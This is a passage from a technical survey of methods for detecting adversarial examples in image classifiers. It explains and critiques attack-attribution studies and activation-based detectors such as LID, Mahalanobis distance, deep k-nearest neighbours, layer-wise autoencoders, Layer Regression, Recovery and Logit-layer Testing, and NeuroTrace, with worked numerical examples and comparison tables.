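The classifiers may be recognising something as simple as the size of the perturbation. Dotter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing perturbations of similar size, but the groups became too uneven to support a conclusion. Their MNIST results need particular caution because a black border makes the size of a perturbation easy to detect. Nicholson and Emanuele plotted two measures of image quality and saw no obvious clusters by attack, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out the possibility.

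Different settings of the same algorithm can also be too similar to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, Dotter and colleagues varied how far the L2 version of DeepFool steps past the boundary, and their classifier distinguished the settings no better than chance. So this difference is hard to detect in the pixels, even if it affects the activations. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four smaller budgets for the L2 version of PGD, accuracy with the JPEG estimate fell from 85% to 72%.

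Nicholson and Emanuele also checked which wrong labels the attacks produced. For each kind of object, PGD and Square tended to produce similar wrong labels, even though PGD follows gradients and Square searches at random. They conclude that the wrong labels depend mostly on the target network's class boundaries. Two perturbations can therefore look very different and still push an image towards the same wrong class. This gives some reason to look for error traces in the late layers.

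Activations may still carry traces of the algorithm that made an adversarial example. Souri and colleagues measured which of a network's weights contributed most to its errors and found that these weights differed between attacks, even when they averaged over thousands of images.

### DeClaW and the attacks it couldn't separate

*Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues) presents DeClaW, which detects adversarial examples and identifies the attack that made them. DeClaW reads 40,960 values at one late layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and compares each with the usual mean and standard deviation for its channel (the group of values that one filter produces). It summarises these comparisons in 176 statistics, such as the number of values more than one standard deviation below the mean. A small network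 uses the statistics to label the input as either clean or the product of one of 11 attacks.

DeClaW detected 96% of adversarial examples, with a false positive rate of 7%. Manohar-Alers and colleagues trained it on all 11 attacks and didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it. Its attribution accuracy was 93.5%, but only after they had merged attacks that it often confused, leaving six groups. One group contained six of the attacks, including DeepFool, CW, Square and a version of PGD with a different loss. BIM and standard PGD remained separate, even though they are nearly the same algorithm, so the classifier may be responding to their settings as much as to how they search.

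The attacks in the large group search in very different ways. They supplied about half of the adversarial examples, so if the test set had the same mix, DeClaW must have caught at least 92% of their examples to reach 96% overall. But it couldn't reliably tell which attack had made each one. A shared error trace would explain both results, though the 176 statistics could also be too coarse to show how the attacks differ.

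### Attribution and unseen algorithms

None of the attribution studies tested an attack algorithm that was missing from the training set. Their classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, so they would label a new attack as one of the known ones or, if the list includes "clean", as clean. Nicholson and Emanuele leave unknown attacks to future work, as do Dotter and colleagues.

High attribution accuracy means that a detector trained on known attacks may learn to rely on traces of those particular algorithms, but it doesn't show whether the detector would catch a new attack. Suppose every attack raises the same few activations and also leaves its own pattern in the pixels. A classifier could then identify the algorithm perfectly, and a detector that read the shared activations would still work on new attacks. If the attacks left only their own patterns, attribution would be just as accurate,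 but the detector could fail on the next algorithm.

Results on attacks that a detector never trained on are more informative. Grosse and colleagues' pixel test, which isn't trained on adversarial examples, detected FGSM but not CW. Zhou and colleagues also treat every attack as unseen, and USAD detected all five. The USAD result is better evidence for a shared trace in the activations than any attribution accuracy, but it applies only to groups of inputs and to attacks that weren't designed to evade the test.

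## How do detectors compare a layer's activations with those of normal inputs?

A detector can judge a single input, rather than a group, by comparing the input's activations with those of clean inputs at the same layer. Most such detectors summarize the clean activations, measure how far a new input's activations are from that summary at each layer, and combine the measurements into one score. The detectors differ in what information they keep from the clean inputs and in whether they need adversarial examples to learn how to combine the measurements.

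### How quickly neighbours accumulate

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a detector that measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from an input. If points lie evenly on a flat sheet, a circle of twice the radius contains four times as many of them. In a solid block, a ball of twice the radius contains eight times as many. The growth rate therefore gives the number of dimensions that the points fill around a given place, which is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The estimate from the k nearest neighbours is

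LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and r_k is the distance to the furthest of the k. For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are −1.39, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −0.69, so the LID is about 1.4. Neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give an average of −0.052 and an LID of about 19.

Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Clean images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, something like a thin curved surface, and an attack that can change every pixel will probably push an image off that surface. The image's neighbours then come from several such surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

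Simply moving a point away from the surface would also raise the estimate. Suppose the point with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 moves 8 units away at a right angle to the surface. The distances become about 8.1, 8.2 and 8.9, and the LID rises from 1.4 to 16, although the neighbours haven't moved. But the LID depends only on the ratios between the distances, not their size, so neighbours at 10, 20 and 40 give the same 1.4 as neighbours at 1, 2 and 4.

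To train the detector, Ma and colleagues took batches of 100 clean images and made two altered copies of each image, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same size. At every layer, they computed each image's LID from its 20 nearest neighbours among the 100 clean images (30 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs). They counted 26 layers in their CIFAR-10 network, so each image had 26 LID values. They then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these values into a probability, to separate the adversarial images from the clean and noisy ones. The noisy copies were included so that the detector would not treat any noise as an attack.

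The detector takes little computation, since it compares each image's activations with those of only 100 clean images. But 20 neighbours out of 100 are hardly local. A random batch from ten classes has about ten images of each, so at least half of an image's neighbours will usually belong to other classes. The estimate may therefore depend more on where the image lies among the classes than on the data's local dimension. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is unstable with so few images, but they argue that the logistic regression makes up for this. Batches of 1,000 improved detection further.

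Ma et al. (2018) reported that a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) achieved an AUROC of 98.9% against the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack on CIFAR-10, and 82.4% against a single-step attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, found that LID was ineffective when the attacker made the examples on a different network.

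### Distance from the average of each class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the neighbours with averages. For each class c they compute μ_c, the average activations of its training images. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how widely the activations vary around their class average and which of them vary together. The detector measures the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

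D(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the vector of activations. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much clean inputs vary along it. Take two uncorrelated activations with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. A change of 1 in the first adds 0.01 to D, while the same change in the second adds 100. Ordinary distance would treat the two changes as equal. This could matter a lot for adversarial examples, whose changes may be small but in directions that clean inputs rarely take.

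Lee and colleagues justify the formula with an argument about softmax. If the activations of each class follow a bell curve in many dimensions, all with the same covariance, then the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. Networks use softmax, so Lee and colleagues reason that their activations "might also follow" such curves. They are right to hedge, because other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. They also show that assigning each image to the class with the smallest distance is about as accurate as the network's own softmax. This is good evidence that the averages and the covariance capture how the classes differ, but weaker evidence about how often clean inputs fall far from every class, which determines the false positive rate.

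The softmax argument applies only to the layer just before the logits, but the detector uses several layers. At the end of each block of the network, it averages each channel over the whole image and computes D from the averages. This discards all information about where in the image an activation was high, but with 512 channels and ten classes, a layer's averages and covariance take up only about a megabyte.

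Before measuring, the detector also shifts the image by a small step in the direction that reduces D, much like FGSM in reverse. Clean inputs tend to move closer to their class than abnormal ones do. When Lee and colleagues gave house-number photographs to a CIFAR-10 network, this step raised the share of photographs detected from 55% to 92%, at an FPR of 5%. That test didn't involve adversarial examples, and the step takes a fair amount of computation because each layer needs its own gradient.

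Finally, a logistic regression gives each layer a weight, and the weighted sum of the layers' scores is the detector's score. Fitting the weights requires adversarial images, although the averages and covariances can be computed from clean images alone. Lee and colleagues used 10% of the test images to fit the weights and evaluated the detector on the rest.

They reported an AUROC of 95.8% against CW on a 34-layer CIFAR-10 network. Their results table lists the figure as an AUROC, but their introduction gives it as the share of CW examples detected while accepting 95% of clean inputs, which would be a considerably stronger result. If the scores for clean and adversarial inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95.8% corresponds to detecting only about 79% of adversarial examples while accepting 95% of clean inputs.

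### The labels of the nearest neighbours

Deep k-nearest neighbours, from Papernot and McDaniel, uses the labels of an input's neighbours rather than their distances. It stores the activations of every training image at every layer. For a new input, it finds the 75 training images with the most similar activations at each layer and counts, for each candidate label, how many of these neighbours have a different label. A high count means the training data gives little support to that label.

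Papernot and McDaniel compare the count with those of 750 or 850 clean images held back as a calibration set, each computed using the image's true label. The support for a candidate label is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as the input's count for that label. The system outputs the label with the most support, and that support is the prediction's credibility.

For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours in total. Suppose 240 of them are labelled "cat" and 60 have other labels. If 30 of the 750 calibration images had at least 60 neighbours with a different label from the image itself, the support for "cat" is 4%. If no other label has more support, the input's credibility is also 4%.

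A defender using credibility can set the false positive rate without any adversarial examples. Rejecting inputs with a credibility below 5% should reject at most about 5% of clean inputs, as long as these resemble the calibration images. By the same reasoning, a threshold of 50% could reject up to half of all clean inputs, which makes Papernot and McDaniel's finding that most adversarial examples had a credibility below 50% less impressive. They plotted credibility against accuracy and gave no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

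Deep k-nearest neighbours also replaces the network's label with its own, so it can sometimes correct the network's mistake as well as flag the attack. On MNIST, it labelled 94% of CW examples correctly, compared with 0.7% for the network alone, because the neighbours in the first layers still belonged to the original class. It labelled only 17% of BIM examples correctly, and Papernot and McDaniel suspect this is because BIM adds real characteristics of the wrong class.

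The main drawback is the amount of storage required, because the first layers of these networks have tens of thousands of activations. At 20,000 activations of four bytes each, storing a single layer for the 60,000 MNIST training images would take about 4.8 gigabytes. Papernot and McDaniel use an approximate search to keep the lookups fast.

Deep k-nearest neighbours adds up the neighbours from all layers, so the order of the layers makes no difference. If an input's neighbours are all cats at two layers and all dogs at two others, the counts are the same whether the sequence runs cat, cat, dog, dog or cat, dog, cat, dog. Katzir and Elovici gave each image one label per layer and built a detector from the sequence of labels. They first reduced each layer's activations to at most 100 principal components to keep the task manageable.

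Their detector gives more weight to unusual switches. From clean images, they estimate pᵢ, the probability that the label changes on reaching layer i. The log-likelihood of a sequence is the sum of log pᵢ over the layers where the label changes and log(1 − pᵢ) over the layers where it doesn't. The detector rejects inputs whose log-likelihood is too low. If 40% of clean images switch at an early layer, a switch there lowers the log-likelihood by 0.4 compared with no switch. At a late layer where only 1% switch, it lowers the log-likelihood by 4.6.

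Adding the terms up like this treats the switches as independent, which they probably aren't. An image that has just changed from cat to dog may well be a borderline case whose label soon changes back.

Katzir and Elovici wanted a detector that would also work on future attacks, so they estimated the probabilities from clean images alone. They did use CW examples to choose the threshold, picking the one that caught the most adversarial examples within a given FPR. But that is always the loosest threshold the FPR allows, so they could have found it using only clean images. Knowledge of the attack may also have influenced their choice of 100 components, which they made by trial and error.

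In 2018 they reported an AUROC of 92% against CW on CIFAR-10. Their abstract gives 95%, which they obtained by leaving out the clean images that the network misclassified.

Carrara and colleagues (2018) also keep the layers in order, but they use distances instead of labels. At each layer, they measure how far the input's activations are from reference points for the classes. They feed these distances, in layer order, to an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence while keeping a memory of earlier steps. Without anyone specifying the rule, the LSTM could learn that an input is suspicious if it starts close to one class and ends close to another, but it has to learn such patterns from adversarial examples.

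### How well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the input from that code. One trained only on clean activations should reconstruct clean ones well and unusual ones badly. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained one autoencoder at the end of each block of a classifier. Each autoencoder reconstructs a layer from that layer's own activations, whereas Yun and colleagues, whose growth factors came up earlier, reconstruct each layer from the final one.

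Each autoencoder provides a reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the activations and their reconstruction, and a latent norm, which is the length of the code. Training pushes the codes towards a bell curve around zero, so a long code is unusual. If clean activations all lie near a line and the code records the position along it, a point far out on the line would have a large latent norm but little error, while a point far to the side of the line's middle would have a small norm but a large error.

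Wójcik and colleagues expected attacks to push inputs away from the surface of clean images more than along it. When they increased the perturbation of individual images up to twice the usual budget, the autoencoder's reconstruction error generally rose more than its latent norm. The error was also more useful for detection. This fits Ma and colleagues' picture of adversarial examples lying just off that surface, although both measures depend on what the autoencoder learned.

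Wójcik and colleagues built two versions of the detector from the same autoencoders. The first uses a conventional classifier trained on clean, noisy and adversarial inputs. The second uses an isolation forest trained only on clean inputs. The forest splits the clean data at random many times and treats an input as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

### Networks trained directly on the activations

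The methods so far all start from someone's idea of what makes activations unusual. Metzen and colleagues instead had their small second network learn the difference from examples. They froze a trained classifier, attacked every training image, and trained the second network to separate the clean activations from the adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10 they used 45,000 clean images and the same number of adversarial ones.

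The second network is convolutional, so it can use each activation's position in the image, which Lee and colleagues discard by averaging. It also doesn't need to store any clean activations after training. But it learns only a boundary between clean images and the attack it trained on, not an explicit description of a clean input.

Metzen and colleagues reported in 2017 that the detector was more than 90% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%. They tested it on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would score 50%. The result surprised them because people couldn't see the changes the attacks made.

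Training can fail, however, even when the adversarial examples are detectable. On ten classes of ImageNet, the detector did no better than chance when it was trained and tested on the faintest version of an iterative attack that limits the L2 size of its changes. A detector trained on a version with three times that limit detected the faintest version with 78% accuracy.

In *DLA* (Dense-Layer Analysis), Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) applied a similar idea to dense layers instead. In a dense layer, every output depends on every activation of the previous layer, and image classifiers usually have such layers near the end. Sperl and colleagues took inspiration from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program a test has run. Neuron coverage, the counterpart for neural networks, records which activations an input switches on. The researchers hypothesized that adversarial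 examples produce a distinctive pattern of coverage in the dense layers, whichever attack made them.

The defender generates adversarial examples against the classifier, records the dense-layer activations for clean and adversarial inputs, and trains a second network on these activations to detect adversarial inputs. Many kinds of network have dense layers, and Sperl and colleagues applied the method to text and audio as well as images. They also reported that it detected attacks that weren't in its training set, and inferred, somewhat optimistically, that it would probably work on future attacks too.

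### Which layers are most useful?

Wójcik and colleagues found that the deepest layers best separated clean from adversarial inputs for BIM, DeepFool, CW and PGD, but an early block was the most informative for FGSM. They suggest that FGSM pushes activations out of their normal range almost immediately, while the more refined attacks keep them inside it for several layers. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern for CW on their CIFAR-10 network, where LID began to separate adversarial examples only in the dense layers near the end and did so best at the softmax output.

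Late layers don't always give the best detection. For DeepFool, Lee and colleagues got a better AUROC from earlier blocks than from the final features, even though they used the same type of network and one of the same datasets as Wójcik and colleagues. The disagreement may be because Lee and colleagues measure distance to the nearest class average, while Wójcik and colleagues use autoencoders. A DeepFool example sits just past the boundary between two classes, so at the last layer it may be no further from the nearest class average than an ambiguous clean image is. Its combination of activations could still be unusual enough for an autoencoder to detect. Metzen and colleagues got their best results from a middle layer for FGSM and BIM, and from a later one for DeepFool.

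The most useful layer therefore seems to depend on both the attack and the measurement, which is a practical reason to measure at several layers and learn how much weight to give each. The learned weights will, however, suit the attacks used in training.

### Training with adversarial examples or without them

LID, Mahalanobis distance, the LSTM, Metzen and colleagues' second network and DLA all need adversarial examples for training. Deep k-nearest neighbours, the label sequence and the isolation forest can work from clean inputs alone.

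A detector trained on one attack can learn a rule that is wrong for another. Ma and colleagues tested an older detector that runs each image through the network 50 times, switching off random activations each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. They trained it on a single-step attack, whose examples tended to give more variable outputs than clean images. Then they tested it on a version of BIM that always takes 50 steps, which pushes examples so far past the boundary that their outputs vary less than those of clean images. The AUROC was 2.65%, so the detector scored nearly every BIM example as less suspicious than a typical clean image. When they trained it on BIM instead, so that it learned to treat low variability as suspicious, the AUROC was 97.3%.

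The drop in performance is usually smaller. Lee and colleagues also fitted their layer weights using only FGSM examples and tested on other attacks. The table gives AUROCs for this training, their usual training, and the two versions of Wójcik and colleagues' detector, all on a 34-layer CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Mahalanobis, trained on this attack | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM | Autoencoders, trained on this attack | Autoencoders, clean data only |
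|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% | 86.4% | 78.2% |
| CW | 95.8% | 93.9% | 95.0% | 74.3% |

Without adversarial examples to train on, the autoencoder detector does only slightly worse against FGSM and BIM but 21 percentage points worse against CW. This is likely because a detector can't learn from clean data which departures from normal matter. The clean-only version uses an isolation forest, which has to treat an odd value at any layer as suspicious, whereas a classifier trained on adversarial examples can learn that CW examples show up mainly in the last blocks. The clean-only version also uses just two numbers per layer instead of the full codes, but that probably isn't the cause, because the trained classifier did almost as well when Wójcik and colleagues restricted it to the same two numbers.

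For the Mahalanobis detector, FGSM was a good substitute for CW but a poor one for DeepFool, and a defender can't know in advance which kind of attack will come. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on larger ones from the same attack, but detectors trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones. Similarly, training on BIM carried over to FGSM, but not the reverse. A defender would therefore do better to train on strong attacks with small perturbations, provided that training succeeds.

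Detectors that use only clean data have a different weakness: they can flag inputs that are unusual but not adversarial. Like USAD, they can raise false alarms over a harmless change such as a new camera. They can also reject clean images that the network misclassifies, as Katzir and Elovici found. Ma and colleagues left such images out of their tests, as did Wójcik and colleagues, who followed Lee and colleagues' procedure. A deployed detector can't leave them out, because the true labels are unknown. The original AUROCs are therefore probably somewhat too high, even for the attacks tested in these papers. Attackers who knew how the detectors worked later defeated several of them.

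## How do detectors check whether the layers agree with one another?

An input's activations can be ordinary at every layer but unusual in combination. Suppose a picture's early activations are typical of cats and its late ones are typical of dogs. A detector that compares each layer separately with clean inputs may miss it, even though clean images rarely combine the two. Several detectors therefore learn how the activations at one layer relate to those at another, and reject inputs that don't fit this relationship.

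An early example is neural-network invariant checking (NIC), which Shiqing Ma, Yingqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes NIC as learning from clean inputs which activation values are normal within a layer and which neurons normally become active in the next one. According to *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024), this takes 2R − 1 models for a network with R hidden layers, plus a classifier to combine their outputs. NIC detected 92% to 100% of adversarial examples on many networks, but both training and detection are slow.

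Deep Neural Rejection attaches classifiers to several intermediate layers, and a final classifier rejects the input if the layers' classifications are inconsistent (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, *Pulling Back the Curtain*, 2025).

### Predicting the late layers from the early ones

Layer Regression, from Mumcu and Yilmaz, needs only one extra model, which predicts late activations from early ones. It relies on their conjecture that an attack changes late activations more than early ones. If so, the early activations of an adversarial example still resemble those of the clean image, and the model will predict roughly the late activations that the clean image would have produced. The actual late activations will be far from that prediction.

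The defender picks three layers, cuts a slice from each, and joins the slices into one vector v. For ResNet-50, the slices come from the first 5, 50 and 10 channels of the chosen layers, and v has 8,330 values. A small network m with two hidden layers predicts the feature vector aₙ₋₁, which holds the activations just before the logits, from v. The detector score is the mean squared error between m(v) and aₙ₋₁. The defender trains m only on clean images, using 40,000 for ImageNet.

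Suppose the feature vector has just one value. For a clean image, m predicts 2.0 and the actual value is 2.1, so the score is 0.1² = 0.01. An attack barely changes the early layers, so the prediction moves only to 2.1. But the actual value jumps to 5.0, so the score rises to 2.9² = 8.41.

Mumcu and Yilmaz derive this gap from the claim that the late layer changes more than the early one, but the late change also has to be large compared with m's own errors. Let d be the change in the feature vector, e the prediction error on the clean image, and s the distance the prediction moves. The error on the adversarial example is at least d − e − s, so it is certain to exceed e only if d > 2e + s. In the example, d is 2.9 and 2e + s is 0.3. If the attack had moved the actual value from 2.1 to 1.9 and left the prediction at 2.0, the score would have stayed at 0.01. A minimum-perturbation attack seems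 more likely to produce such a small change.

The small network, m, must also be less sensitive than the classifier layers it imitates. Those layers turn slightly altered early activations into very different late ones. A perfect copy would do the same, so its error would be zero for both clean and adversarial inputs. Layer Regression therefore works only if m is accurate on clean images but too smooth to reproduce the effect of an attack, and making m more powerful could eventually make the detector worse.

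The choice of layers involves a similar trade-off. An attack changes the first layer least, but predicting the feature vector from that layer requires approximating nearly the whole network. Predicting from a layer near the end is easier, but the attack has already changed that layer, so the prediction shifts along with the attacked feature vector. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared four choices on DeiT, a transformer classifier, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives AUROCs against PGD and against PIF, an iterative attack that changes patches of pixels.

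| Attention layers used, of 25 | PGD | PIF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.7% | 74.4% |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 86.7% | 97.2% |
| 8, 13 and 17 | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Last | 56.7% | 52.1% |

Mumcu and Yilmaz recommend picking three layers at random between one fifth and four fifths of the way through the network. Both three-layer choices in the table satisfy that rule, but their results against PIF differ by more than 20 percentage points. A defender who wants the better one has to test the candidates against attacks, so the detector isn't entirely independent of adversarial examples, even though m never trains on them.

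Layer Regression took about 0.0004 seconds per image. EPS-AD, a detector that runs a large image-generating model, took 3 seconds on the same computer. Mumcu and Yilmaz say their method is 1.3 million times faster, but by these timings it is about 7,500 times faster.

### Reconstructing the middle layers from the final one

Yun and colleagues make the prediction in the opposite direction, with the small reconstruction networks that came up earlier. In their Recovery Testing (RT), the network R_k reconstructs layer k's activations z_k from z_L, the activations of the last layer before the logits. The error at layer k is

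e_k = ‖z_k − R_k(z_L)‖²

If an attack has made the final activations for a cat image resemble those for a dog, the reconstructions will probably resemble a dog's too, and the error will be large wherever the actual activations still resemble a cat's.

RT combines the errors from K layers into one score:

RT = (log K − H(p)) · log(ē)

Here ē is the mean error, p is the softmax of the K errors, and H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k is the entropy of p. The entropy is log K when all the errors are equal and close to 0 when one is much larger than the rest. The first factor measures how concentrated the errors are, and log(ē) measures how large they are. This design is based on Yun and colleagues' assumption that an attack's effect grows sharply at only a few layers.

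Two sets of errors across four layers can have the same mean, 1.25, but different scores. If all four errors are 1.25, the first factor is 0, so the score is 0. If the errors are 5, 0, 0 and 0, softmax gives the first layer 98% of the weight. The entropy is then about 0.12, so the first factor is 1.39 − 0.12 = 1.27 and the score is 1.27 × log(1.25) ≈ 0.28.

When the mean error ē is below 1, log(ē) is negative, and the formula can give concentrated errors a lower score than evenly spread ones, even though concentrated errors should be more suspicious. For example, errors of 2, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and give a score of about −0.32, while four errors of 0.5 give 0.

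Large errors cause a different problem, because softmax depends on the differences between errors rather than their ratios. Errors of 500, 490, 490 and 490 count as almost completely concentrated, even though they differ by only 2%. Errors this large are quite possible, since each e_k sums squared differences over all of a layer's activations. How well the first factor measures concentration therefore depends on the scale of the activations.

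Like m in Layer Regression, the recovery networks mustn't reproduce the attack's effect too well. Yun and colleagues' proof that RT works assumes that a reconstruction barely changes when the final activations change. They found that cutting the recovery networks from five layers to two raised the average AUROC by 1.9 percentage points, and took this as support for using smoother networks. But most of the gain came from detecting the Square attack, and the AUROC against PGD fell by 2 points.

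### Testing the logits with small changes to the image

RT can't check the logits, because no later layer exists from which to reconstruct them. Yun and colleagues' Logit-layer Testing (LT) covers this gap by slightly transforming the image and comparing the effect on the output with the effect on the intermediate layers. It uses up to about six transformations. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is the average over the transformations g of

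log( H(p(x)) · Δℓ_g / Δz_g )

H(p(x)) is the entropy of the class probabilities for the original image, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. Δz_g is the average squared change in the intermediate activations. Δℓ_g is the squared distance between the class probabilities for the transformed image and a vector with a 1 for the originally predicted class and 0s elsewhere.

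Each transformation initially leaves the image unchanged and is then trained on clean images to minimize LT. The trained transformations alter the intermediate activations of clean images but hardly affect their predicted class. An adversarial example should be less stable, particularly if it lies close to a decision boundary.

But Δℓ_g is also large whenever the network is unsure about the transformed image, even if it was just as unsure about the original. The table shows four made-up images in a two-class problem, with Δz_g fixed at 1.

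| Image | Probability of predicted class | After transformation | LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, clear | 99% | 99% | −11.4 |
| Clean, ambiguous | 60% | 60% | −1.5 |
| Adversarial, near a boundary | 70% | 40% | −0.8 |
| Adversarial, confident | 99% | 0% | −2.2 |

LT can detect a confident adversarial example if the transformation undoes the attack. But the ambiguous clean image scores even higher, although the transformation didn't change its probabilities, so any threshold that catches the adversarial example also rejects the clean image.

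### Combining the recovery and logit scores

RT and LT use different scales, so Yun and colleagues convert each into a value on a standard bell curve according to its rank among clean images. A score higher than 97.7% of clean scores becomes 2, and one lower than 97.7% of them becomes −2. The combined score is

RLT = RT_norm² + LT_norm²

where RT_norm and LT_norm are the converted values. Squaring treats unusually low scores as just as suspicious as unusually high ones. This partly makes up for the negative logarithm, since a concentrated set of small errors can still stand out by having an abnormally low RT. But RLT can also reject a clean image because the recovery networks reconstruct it unusually well, or because its class is unusually stable.

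Combining the scores makes the detector less sensitive to each one. If the converted scores were independent, 5% of clean images would have an RLT above 6.0. An image with an average LT would then need an RT_norm beyond ±2.45 to be rejected. If the detector rejected only high values of RT, an RT_norm above 1.64 would be enough at the same false positive rate. Combining the scores makes sense if different attacks affect different scores and the defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

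Yun and colleagues use separate sets of clean images for training, ranking the scores, and setting the threshold. With 1,000 images for this last step and a target false positive rate of 5%, the threshold would be the 951st-lowest score. On a 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, the added networks have 2.6 million parameters, about 1.5 times as many as the classifier. BEYOND, another detector, uses an external model with about 12 times as many parameters as the classifier.

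### Following a path of class averages

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, check agreement by comparing an input's activations with class averages, rather than by predicting activations. For each class, they average the activations of its training images at the end of each residual block and scale the average to length 1. A class's averages at successive blocks form its feature path. At every block, the detector measures the cosine similarity between the input's activations and each class's average (1 means they point in the same direction). It then takes a weighted sum of each class's similarities across the blocks and rejects the input if the highest sum is below a threshold.

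Suppose a detector averages an image's similarity to a class's path over four layers. A clean image of a cat has similarities to the cat path of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.75. An adversarial version has similarities to the cat path of 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.45, and to the dog path of 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.55. Both averages are below the threshold of 0.6855 that Sun and colleagues used, so the detector would reject the adversarial version. It catches the attack because it compares every layer with the same class. If it took the best match at each layer separately, the average would be 0.725, and the attack would get through.

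On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 80.3% of adversarial examples for a 20-layer residual network and 82.8% for an 18-layer one. Sun and colleagues made the examples with AutoPGD, a version of PGD from AutoAttack, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. They trained the 20-layer network until its activations clustered tightly by class, but detection worked just as well on the ordinary 18-layer network, so the method doesn't seem to need tight clusters. The defender needs adversarial examples to set the threshold, which is the value that best separates clean scores from adversarial ones, although Sun and colleagues say the method uses no prior information about attacks.

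Sun and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, but their other results imply a minimum. When their detector flags an image, they replace the network's label with a vote among three middle layers. This raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 5% to 44% for the 20-layer network, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.0% to 82.8%. A clean image's label can change only if the detector flags it, so the detector must have flagged at least 9% of clean images. The same calculation gives at least 12% for the 18-layer network. Detecting about 80% of adversarial examples is much less impressive with that many false positives.

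The weak point is probably the class averages at the earlier layers, where the network has barely begun to separate the classes. Mizrahi and colleagues address this by attaching a small network to each chosen layer and training it on clean images to cluster each class around a learned centre. Other detectors, such as deep k-nearest neighbours, can then use these better-separated activations.

### Building a graph of the signals between layers

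*NeuroTrace* represents the network's whole computation for one input as a graph. Each node stands for one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a dense layer, and the graph leaves out nodes whose activations are very small. Each node records the mean, L2 norm and sparsity of its activations. An edge connects two nodes if one contributes to the other, and it carries the weight the classifier learned for that connection. For a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, a graph has about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 edges.

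A graph neural network classifies each graph as clean or adversarial. In each of three rounds, every node combines its own record with an average of its neighbours' records, so its final record reflects layers up to three steps away. The detector then averages the records of all the nodes and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. Unlike Layer Regression and RT, it has to train on adversarial examples.

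*NeuroTrace* covers six attacks on CIFAR-10. FGSM, PGD and AutoPGD (APGD) use the classifier's gradient. The other three, Square, SPSA and SIA, are black-box attacks. SPSA estimates the gradient from queries, and SIA transforms the image to make its perturbations transfer between networks. In one experiment, the detector was trained and tested on the same attack. In another, it was trained on the gradient attacks and tested on the black-box ones, or the reverse.

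| Attack | AUROC, same attack | TPR at 1% FPR, same attack | AUROC, other type | TPR at 1% FPR, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 99.6% | 90.5% | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| APGD | 99.7% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Square | 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| SPSA | 99.9% | 97% | 99.8% | 93.3% |
| SIA | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

A detector trained on all six attacks at once had an AUROC of 100% against each. The graphs also worked on inputs other than images. *NeuroTrace* includes two malware classifiers, with one attack on each, and the detector separated clean from adversarial inputs perfectly for both.

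The best evidence here that different attack algorithms leave a shared trace is that a detector trained only on gradient attacks also detected black-box attacks, and vice versa. But the tests appear to have been very small. All the detection rates in that experiment are multiples of 1/30, which is consistent with using 30 clean and 30 adversarial images. With so few clean images, a single false alarm would exceed a 1% FPR, and even no false alarms would be compatible with a true FPR of several per cent. The attacks could also change each colour value by up to 0.3 (about 76/255), almost ten times the usual budget of 8/255, and changes that large should be easier to detect.

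It's also unclear how much the connections between layers contribute. The classifier's weights don't depend on the input, so two graphs can differ only in their node records and in which nodes and edges they include. The average graph had 2,330 nodes for FGSM, PGD and Square alike, and the edge counts differed by less than 0.2%. The detector may therefore rely mainly on the activation statistics in the nodes, much as DeClaW relies on its 176 statistics. Removing the edges and the node records in turn would settle this, but *NeuroTrace* leaves that experiment to future work.

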